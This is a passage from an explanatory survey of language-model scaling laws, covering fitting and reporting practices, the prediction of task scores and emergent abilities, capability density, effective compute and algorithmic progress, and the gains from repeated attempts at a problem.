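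A forecast that is 4% off in loss can be about tenfold off in compute, which is comparable to a 14-fold gap. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, cutting Gopher's compute budget to a tenth raises the lowest achievable loss from 1.97 to 2.05, or 4%. Over 90% of the loss at that scale is floor, so even a crude forecast of the total will be close in percentage terms.

Choshen and colleagues found no widely adopted change in model design that rested on a loss difference of less than 4%, so extrapolations accurate to within 4% can help a laboratory choose between designs. But they are much less reliable for estimating the compute needed to reach a given loss, or for expressing better training methods as an equivalent amount of extra compute.

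### How researchers fit and report these laws

Several of the choices researchers make in deriving a scaling law can change the result. One is the Chinchilla team's use of a parabola to find the best model size for a fixed compute budget. A parabola is symmetric, but the formula's curve is steeper on one side whenever α and β differ. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Czech and colleagues (2026) found a systematic bias in this method when the sizes tested span a wide range, the sizes are not centred on the best one, or the exponents are unequal. More runs of the same kind would not remove this bias. The agreement between the three Chinchilla methods is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, although Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found the recommended number of tokens per weight fairly robust to the known discrepancies.

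Li and colleagues tested other choices by refitting the formula to three sets of runs, including Chinchilla's. In their most worrying result, the best ratio of tokens to weights on large budgets came out below 18 when they used only models with at most 18 tokens per weight, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. A researcher who expects a particular ratio and trains models near it may therefore find it confirmed. Training every model with the same learning rate or leaving out the largest models also changed the law dramatically.

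The starting point of the search also mattered. On the Chinchilla data, a search that began at the published coefficients ended almost exactly where it started, even though searching from the full grid of starting points found a better fit. When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan's form to their data, it consistently implied that the best amount of training text was a single token. They suspect this is partly because the original paper reported so little about its procedure.

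Such gaps are common. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and counted what each one reported:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of how the models were trained | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| A description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
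| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Only a third of the papers share the data needed to repeat the fit. Of the papers that state how many data points they used, most used fewer than 50, and one used four. Li and colleagues add that most of the papers did not meaningfully validate their law. Those that did mostly trained a few larger models and checked whether those models fell near the curve.

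Li and colleagues propose a checklist on which authors report the form of the equation and the reasons for it, how they trained the models and counted weights and compute, which measurements they used or dropped, and how they ran the fit, including the penalty, the search routine and its starting points. Authors would also provide their code and some validation of the law. Li and colleagues say that no known set of choices guarantees a good fit. The checklist would not have prevented the Chinchilla team's error, but if the team had published its code and losses, other researchers could have found the error without reconstructing the data from a figure.

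For estimating a scaling law on a limited budget, Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models of different sizes, because a single unlucky run can spoil a fit to fewer. Several small models can be more useful than one large one. They also recommend including losses from partway through each run, but leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens. For some model families, discarding these early losses reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

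The Chinchilla team argued that losses from unfinished runs are misleadingly high, but other researchers have used them to fit the formula. Li and colleagues found that using them only sometimes gave steadier fits and results closer to the published Chinchilla law. Closeness to that law is a poor test, because problems were later found in its coefficients. Choshen and colleagues tested how well fits predicted the losses of larger models left out of the fitting, and fits that used only final losses did significantly worse.

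## Formulas that predict task scores and sudden abilities

The Chinchilla formula predicts a language model's loss, but users and regulators want to know whether the model can add numbers, answer medical questions or write working code. Researchers have tried to predict these abilities by adding another equation that converts loss into a benchmark score.

### From compute to loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 language models with 11 million to 6.9 billion weights to test this method. Their equation for loss is the Chinchilla formula with α and β set equal. If C is compute and M is the number of training tokens per weight, it becomes

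L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

They then fitted a link function, which turns loss into an error rate (the share of questions that the language model gets wrong):

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, while k and γ set how fast the error rate falls as the loss decreases. Putting the predicted loss into the link function gives a predicted error rate for a model that nobody has trained yet.

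With invented values of ε = 0.8, k = 4 and γ = 1, losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 give error rates of 60%, 47% and 26%. Each equal drop in loss reduces the error rate by more than the one before, so under this formula scores can't level off or get worse as loss falls. With these values, the formula must fail below a loss of 1.61, where it predicts a negative error rate.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss equation to five small models and the link function to those five plus one with 1.4 billion weights. They then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion weights, which took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. With a training text called RedPajama, the forecast of the loss was off by 0.7%. The forecast of the average error rate on 17 benchmarks was off by only 0.05%. Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse, as these relative errors for three training texts show:

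| Benchmark | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible ending) | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average of 17 benchmarks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the average still depended heavily on which models were included in the fit. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-weight model raised the error on RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.64%. Five small models were too few to determine the curve's three coefficients reliably.

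The 17 benchmarks were limited to those on which at least one model with 154 million weights had beaten chance by ten percentage points, which leaves out any ability that appears only in larger models. Gadre and colleagues report that adding benchmarks with scores near chance did not invalidate their results. Still, predicting the average accurately is more useful to a laboratory comparing training recipes than to a regulator worried about one dangerous ability.

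### How often single tasks follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 benchmarks that Gadre's team had run and sorted them by how scores changed as loss improved. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores rose predictably. The other 28 fell into five categories:

- inverse: the score falls as loss improves
- nonmonotonic: it switches between rising and falling
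- noisy: it rises, but with wide scatter around the trend
- trendless: it stays flat or varies too much to show a trend
- breakthrough: it starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off

They sorted the benchmarks by eye, so another team might not get exactly 39%. Their reason was that researchers would disagree about formal criteria too. The models were also small. On 29 of the 46 benchmarks, no model with 154 million weights beat chance by ten points, and some benchmarks may look trendless only because they were too hard for most of the models.

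A comparison with a second set of experiments, by Magnusson and colleagues, supports that suspicion. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed a clear trend in Gadre's data but none in Magnusson's, which covered a narrower range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's data but rose and fell in Gadre's, where the test offered fewer answer options. A benchmark's category therefore depends on the experiment as well as the task.

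The relation between loss and task score also depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. For HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fall on one curve when loss is measured on C4, but on two separate curves when it is measured on computer code. For CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reverses which training text looks better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked ability across changes of model size, design and even tokenizer, as long as the training text stayed the same. A link function fitted to models trained on one text may therefore fail for models trained on another.

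*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) identifies a further difficulty, specific to multiple-choice tests. To predict the score, a researcher must predict how probability moves among the wrong options as well as how much the right option gets. For example, a language model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

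### Smooth progress that looks sudden

The breakthrough category was well known long before this survey. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Arithmetic became a standard example of an emergent ability.

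Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a language model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In the invented example below, the loss on the answer tokens halves each time the model size grows tenfold, and p is e^(−loss).

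| Model size | Loss per answer token | p | Wrong tokens out of ten | Exact answers (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 0.449 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.670 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.819 | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 0.905 | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

As models get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the number of exact answers stays close to zero at first and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the smallest model has a 97% chance of getting none right, so it appears to lack the ability, though it would get about three right on 10,000 questions.

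Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they asked more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Exact scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n implies for an answer of n tokens.

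"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those rules, because if most do, most of the jumps would appear under them anyway. A more direct test rescored the outputs of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks by the probability given to the right option, and the jumps disappeared.

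The formula p^10 is only probability theory. Its predictive content comes from the assumptions that errors are independent and that p improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. With p at 0.905, exact answers could be as common as 90.5% if the errors all fall in the same few answers, or as rare as 5% if they are spread as evenly as possible. Because this range is so wide, a result near the formula's prediction of 36.8% would be informative.

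If the assumptions hold, a researcher can predict the jump. After measuring p in the two smallest models in the table, they could have extrapolated the loss and forecast a score of 36.8% for the model with 100 billion weights. Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors, because summing over ten tokens multiplies any error in the loss by ten. If the loss at that size were 0.15 instead of 0.10, the score would be 22%.

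The argument doesn't explain why p starts to improve on a given task, or at what size. The jump still matters, since a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some jumps remain even when the scoring rule is changed. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one much better at a task than the other. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly even though single runs jump.

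### Which claims about scaling could fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, divide the idea that more compute brings more ability into two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that loss falls as a power law of compute, which would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They call this appeal to unpredictability "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". The strong hypothesis doesn't name the abilities or say when they will appear, so no result can contradict it. If a larger model shows nothing new, a proponent can still expect new abilities from the next one.

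They find the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss mainly for its supposed connection to ability. The usual argument for that connection is that a system can predict text well only by compressing it, and the best compression amounts to simulating the world that produced the text. A link function such as Gadre's tests part of the connection without relying on this argument.

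Their objection to the strong hypothesis is sound, and the definition by Wei and colleagues makes the problem worse. Under that definition, an ability no longer counts as emergent once someone predicts it from smaller models, so a successful forecast can never refute the claim about emergent abilities.

The weak hypothesis, however, is harder to refute than they suggest. A plain power law rules out loss levelling off, but the Chinchilla formula includes a floor and so predicts it. If researchers can add a floor after seeing the loss flatten, few results could refute the hypothesis.

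The objection does not apply to a forecast that names a task and a threshold. For example, "A model trained with 10²⁴ operations will get at least half of these three-digit subtractions right" could easily turn out to be false. But such a forecast is not a version of the strong hypothesis, because it treats the ability as predictable, and its failure would not refute the general claim.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that a test score may not measure the ability it is supposed to, and naming a threshold does not answer that objection. IQ tests, for example, are meaningful for humans because performance on different tests is highly correlated. They say that language models' results lack the right correlations, so the IQ of 150 that commentators have credited to GPT-4 may not measure its intelligence. They recommend using several kinds of metric and preregistering experiments, which means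 publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis beforehand.

### A preregistered forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did preregister forecasts for tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available language models on eight standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of those scores, S₁ to S₃, captured about 97% of the variation. They predicted the score on a further task from these three numbers:

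score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + v), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a sudden ability would be its steep middle part. The team fitted the four coefficients to weaker models and tested the curve on stronger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they excluded one of the eight benchmarks, a set of school maths problems, because it might have made the prediction too easy. Their baseline was also an S-curve, but it used only training compute to predict scores. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean square) on the stronger models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

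| Task | From compute | From other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The same method predicted the scores of held-out models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

All of these models already existed when the team fitted its curves. For a stricter test, the team published the curves in May 2024 and promised to check them after four months. By September it had 20 new models to check them against, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, and it reports that the curves predicted the new scores accurately.

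Some of these successes are more informative than others. The subtraction curve is already above 99.9% for a model as capable as a Llama 2 trained with 10²⁴ operations, so for strong new models, always predicting a perfect score would have been about as accurate. The curve for Persian questions climbs from 19% to 70% between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so forecasts there could have been much further off.

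The forecasts were also conditional on the new model's scores on the other benchmarks, so nobody can make them until the model exists. To forecast a score before training, a laboratory would also have to predict S₁ to S₃ from compute. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models these numbers, especially S₁, rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line differs between families. Their results are good evidence that supposedly emergent abilities improve along with ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict how much compute a new family will need to reach a given score.

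### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that can bend as often as the data require. With one bend, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance, x is compute, model size or the amount of training data, and a is a limit that y approaches. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the rest is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. When x is far above d, that factor is close to (x/d)^(−c), so the exponent changes to −(c₀ + c). The break is at d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds another factor with its own c, d and f. The equation has three coefficients with no breaks, six with one break and twelve with three.

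This flexibility is useful because a single power law cannot fit double descent, which *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes as a curve that falls, suddenly rises and then falls again. But Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their equation can fit any smooth curve, so the case for it depends on how well it extrapolates.

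Compared with four simpler forms, the formula extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The runners-up were best on 14% and 10%, respectively. On one unit-conversion task, however, the formula's error was about seven times that of the best rival.

In most of these tests, however, the fitted data included the region around a break, so the equation only had to continue the curve. Predicting a break from earlier data is much harder. When Caballero's team trained models to add four-digit numbers, the curve turned sharply downwards at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point averaged more than 1,000 training runs.

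Critics object that the equation therefore can't be used to predict when the next break will come. Its defenders reply that it can if the break is gradual and researchers average enough runs to remove the noise. The algebra supports both sides, depending on the value of f. Halfway to the break, at x = d/2, a break with c = 1 and f = 1 has already lowered the power-law part of the curve by a third, which is easy to detect. With f = 0.1, the reduction is only 0.01%, which would be invisible in almost any real experiment. Nobody knows f for a break that has not happened yet, so a forecaster can't tell which case applies.

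Caballero and colleagues call a curve emergent if it has at least one break, a definition that covers nearly every plot in their paper. Unlike Wei's definition, theirs allows an emergent ability to be predictable, but anyone who extrapolates such a curve assumes it won't break again. If it does, they can always add another break afterwards and recover a close fit.

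## Capability density and effective compute

A new language model often matches the scores of an older one several times larger. Researchers tend to express this progress as a ratio, for example by saying that the new model is equivalent to an old one twice its size.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call one such ratio capability density. They estimate how large a model from a fixed reference family would have to be to match a given language model's score, then divide that size by the language model's real size:

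ρ = f⁻¹(S)/N

Here S is the score, N is the model size, and f is the curve that gives the reference family's score at each size. If a language model with 10 billion weights scores 60%, and a reference model would need 20 billion weights to match it, the first model's density is 2.

It would be tempting to add that density explains the score, since a reference model with 2 × 10 billion weights also gets 60%. But this agreement is guaranteed:

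f(ρ·N) = f(f⁻¹(S)) = S

The ratio came from the score, so putting it back into the curve returns the same score. If the language model had scored 35%, its density would have been lower, but the predicted score would still have matched the real one exactly. Because of this fitted-ratio circularity, a plot of "predicted" against real scores for a hundred language models would show a straight line.

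A ratio gains predictive content when researchers measure it under one set of conditions and apply it, unchanged, under another, where it could turn out to be wrong. If a density of 2 is a property of a language model with 10 billion weights, that model should also match the 20-billion-weight reference on a new benchmark. If it is a property of the training method, a model with 30 billion weights trained in the same way should match a reference with 60 billion. If the best density follows a trend, researchers can extend the trend to forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet.

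### The Densing law

The trend is what Xiao and colleagues call the Densing law:

ln ρ_max = A·t + B

where ρ_max is the highest density at time t, in days since the release of Meta's Llama 1 in February 2023.

To build the reference curve, the team trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million weights. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, but without the constant term for irreducible loss, to the loss on the answers to benchmark questions. Most of these models were too small to beat random guessing, so the team used larger models, mainly from its own MiniCPM-3 series, to fit the relationship between loss and score. The team also had to choose how much text the hypothetical reference models were trained on, and set it at 1 trillion tokens.

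The team then computed the density of 29 language models from their scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, and later models such as Gemma-2-9B reached about 3. The fitted slope was A = 0.0073 per day, so the best density doubled every ln 2/0.0073 = 95 days. The fitted line explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91).

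That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the line is fitted only to the record-holders. Records can never go down, so a rising line will usually fit them well. The predictive content is in the rate. If the best density doubles every three and a half months, it would rise from 3 to about 350 in two years, and a language model with 1 billion weights would then match a reference model with 350 billion.

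In the paper's only held-out test, the team left two models with tens of billions of weights out of the fit between loss and score, and the curve predicted their scores well from their losses. This supports the measurement method but doesn't test the trend. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, describes the later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. The rate hardly changed when the team added newer models, which is mildly encouraging, but this was a new fit. A forecast published in 2024 and checked in 2025 would have been stronger evidence.

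On MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found that the slope rose from 0.0048 before the release of ChatGPT to 0.0073 afterwards, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. They present this acceleration as a corollary of the law, but an exponential law with a constant rate does not allow the rate to change.

Xiao and colleagues also cite the lowest price for a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267. The Densing law would account for a factor of about 67 over those 20 months, and they attribute the rest to better software for running the models. Prices also depend on chips and profit margins, so a much smaller fall would have been just as easy to explain.

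### Does density stay constant?

According to Tsinghua University, capability density rests on the hypothesis that models of different sizes have the same density if they come from the same manufacturing process and are fully trained. This is a substantive claim, but the words "fully trained" make it hard to refute. Llama 3.1's largest model, with 405 billion weights, did not have the highest density, and Xiao and colleagues explain that developers usually can't fully optimise the training of such large models. Unless researchers define full training beforehand, they can attribute any exception to incomplete training.

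Density also doesn't adjust for how much text a model was trained on. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one with 23 billion weights trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model's density is therefore 2.9, even though its developers used no new method and training it took five times as much compute. With 70 billion weights and the same 15 trillion tokens, the density would be about 21. These figures use Chinchilla's coefficients rather than those of Xiao and colleagues, but any reference curve with a fixed amount of text has this problem. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so part of the trend in density probably reflects developers using more compute to train small models.

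The clearest test of constancy across benchmarks used obscure facts. Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can make reasoning more compact but can't compress arbitrary facts. If an institution could have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, however good the method. Li wrote 1,400 questions on topics such as founding years and little-known researchers, and tested language models of known size on them.

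A tenfold increase in model size raises accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. If the Densing law applies here, density doubles every 3.5 months and so grows tenfold in 11.6 months. Accuracy at a fixed size should then rise by 15/11.6, or about 1.29 points, a month. Across 100 models, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

Two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran an earlier version of the analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to 1.5 trillion. But the trend over time stayed near zero in every check they ran.

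Li calls the result a falsification of the Densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover factual recall, and their reading is fairer than Li's. Li's trend also describes typical models, whereas the law describes the best ones. The result does refute the idea that a language model has a single density across all tasks. A model can have a density of 3 on mathematics and 1 on obscure facts, so a density is incomplete without a named benchmark. Xiao and colleagues expect to replace their benchmarks as scores approach the maximum, and density could follow a different trend on the new set.

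### The HUMBUG production function

Economists had a similar dispute half a century earlier. The Cobb-Douglas production function gives a country's output Y in terms of its labour L and capital K:

Y = A·L^a·K^(1−a)

A stands for the level of technology. The function often fits national data very closely, with an exponent a near wages' share of income, as the theory of competitive markets implies. Anwar Shaikh argued in *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (1974) that accounting alone guarantees this.

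National accounts split output into wages and profits. With a wage rate w and a profit rate r,

Y = w·L + r·K

Suppose that wages always take the same share s of output, so that w·L = s·Y and r·K = (1 − s)·Y. Raising the first equation to the power s and the second to the power 1 − s, and multiplying them, gives

(w·L)^s · (r·K)^(1−s) = s^s · (1−s)^(1−s) · Y

and therefore

Y = B · w^s · r^(1−s) · L^s · K^(1−s)

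where B = 1/(s^s·(1−s)^(1−s)) is a constant. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, with exponents equal to the income shares and with B·w^s·r^(1−s) in the place of A. The derivation assumes nothing about how factories turn labour and capital into goods. Its only empirical content is that the shares are constant.

Shaikh took points on a graph that spelled the word HUMBUG, combined them with the American profit shares that the economist Robert Solow had used in 1957, and applied Solow's method. Solow had calculated the growth in output that labour and capital, weighted by their income shares, did not explain. He attributed this remainder, now called the Solow residual, to technology, removed it from the data and fitted a curve to what was left. With this method, the HUMBUG points fit a Cobb-Douglas curve almost perfectly.

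Solow (1974), in *Law of Production and Laws of Algebra*, replied that the method assumes a production function exists and works out how technology must have changed, so it was never a test of that assumption. A proper test would fit the function directly, with technology following a smooth trend over time, and the HUMBUG data fail that test. Critics of production functions were not persuaded, because a trend flexible enough to follow w^s·r^(1−s) will restore the fit for any data with constant shares.

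In his reply, Solow defends the residual well as a way of interpreting data, but he concedes that the close fit was no evidence for the function. A direct fit can be evidence for the function only if the researcher restricts how A may vary before looking at the data. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that Shaikh's own evidence for the labour theory of value, a high correlation between labour values and the sales of each industry, also comes from manipulating accounting identities.

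### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement from better model designs, training methods and text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually estimate it in the same way as the Solow residual, by attributing to it whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, its compute multiplier is 3, and its effective compute is three times the compute actually used.

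For a single pair of methods, this is as circular as density. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided the circularity by restricting how the multiplier may change. They replaced model size N and training text D in the Chinchilla formula with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N·e^(g·t) and D_eff = D·e^(h·t)

where t is the publication date in years. Compute is proportional to N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The team fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on three standard collections of text. Their coefficients imply g = 0.06 and h = 0.90, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.96 years, or just under nine months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The split between g and h is not identifiable,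 because neither rate differs reliably from zero on its own, but their sum does.

This is much closer to the direct test that Solow recommended. If progress had come in bursts, a steady exponential would have fitted badly. Ho and colleagues also held out one language model at a time and predicted its loss from the others, and the predictions explained about 91% of the variation. This is a real check, but they used the same procedure to choose among some 90 versions of the formula, and the fit always included models similar in date and size to the one held out.

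Ho and colleagues then extrapolated the trend, which implies that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were worth 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute would have grown 22-billion-fold. They warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and that some improvements might work only at large scales.

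Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be biased because laboratories don't choose their compute at random. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) considers the case where part of an algorithm's quality is unobserved and affects how much compute its developers use. If developers with better algorithms use more compute, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' success to compute and understates algorithmic progress; if they use less, it overstates progress. Whitfill's summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports errors of up to fourfold in simulations and weak evidence that the published estimate is nine times too high.

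*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, shows how sensitive these multipliers are. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that it equals k·ln(compute) + b, where b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's models, using a single training recipe within each family.

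| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The average value of k implies progress of about 6× a year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest change in its value changes this estimate a lot. If k really differs between recipes, and the variation isn't just noise, then the recipes' lines have different slopes. The distance between them is therefore not fixed, and no single multiplier relates one recipe to the other.

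### When the multiplier depends on scale

The same is true of losses. Suppose that the loss above the floor is c₁·C^(−p) for an old method and c₂·C^(−q) for a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute C′ such that c₁·C′^(−p) = c₂·C^(−q). The multiplier is

C′/C = (c₁/c₂)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the multiplier keeps growing with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a multiplier of 2 at 10¹⁵ operations and 1,000 at 10²⁵. One experiment is enough to measure a multiplier known to be constant, but otherwise researchers have to test at many scales.

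Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, comparing the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 it needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to 2017 budgets gave about 77 times. By contrast, the changes they tested that came after the original transformer hardly altered the exponent. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements also predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but all of them together gave 7.9×.

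The total efficiency gain since the LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, was 3,360×. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute between model size and training data as the Chinchilla team recommended contributed a factor of 3.7. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress might amount to only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years.

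The exact totals are unreliable because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930×, twice the later figure. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the multiplier's growth between the two measured losses doesn't depend on the long extrapolation.

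The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Suppose a series of transformers uses a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token, and the compute budget grows about fourfold a year. The multiplier grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer. No new design is introduced during the series in either case.

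The trend that Ho and colleagues found could mean either that researchers keep discovering methods that help at every scale, or that a few old discoveries keep becoming more valuable as budgets grow. These explanations are hard to separate because date and compute rose together in the historical data. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula with different or changing exponents, and these explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in held-out models, about as much as the version they chose.

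If compute stopped growing, effective compute would continue to double every eight or nine months under the first explanation, but most of the progress would stop under the second. This difference matters for forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which makes such forecasts less plausible.

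Some multipliers seem to be constant. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compared a new design with a mixture-of-experts model at four scales, and the multiplier stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 with no trend. The fitted exponents of the two designs agreed to three digits, as the formula above requires. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that the multipliers for other design changes increased with scale. Anyone using a multiplier therefore has to check that it is constant for that particular improvement, over the range of compute where they intend to use it.

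Even a multiplier measured at many scales might not hold under new conditions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that a single multiplier is the wrong model of past progress, but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods, and the relationship that Gundlach and colleagues measured could change.

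## Power laws from repeated attempts

Developers can use extra compute to run a language model rather than train it. Because a language model draws its tokens at random, its answers to the same problem can differ, and it may solve a problem on the fiftieth attempt even if it usually fails. The benefit of further attempts often follows a power law, and the mathematics behind it is unusually well understood.

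### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and 250 at each problem in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, made up of real bugs in published software. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

On SWE-bench Lite, one open model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated attempts raised the share solved by a Pythia model with only 160 million weights from 0.27% to 57%.

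These figures assume a reliable way to tell the right answer from thousands of wrong ones. A proof checker or software tests can often do that, but without such a check, much of the gain disappears. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of MATH problems that Llama 3 8B solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

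The law they proposed describes the average success rate after k attempts:

−ln(success) = a·k^(−b)

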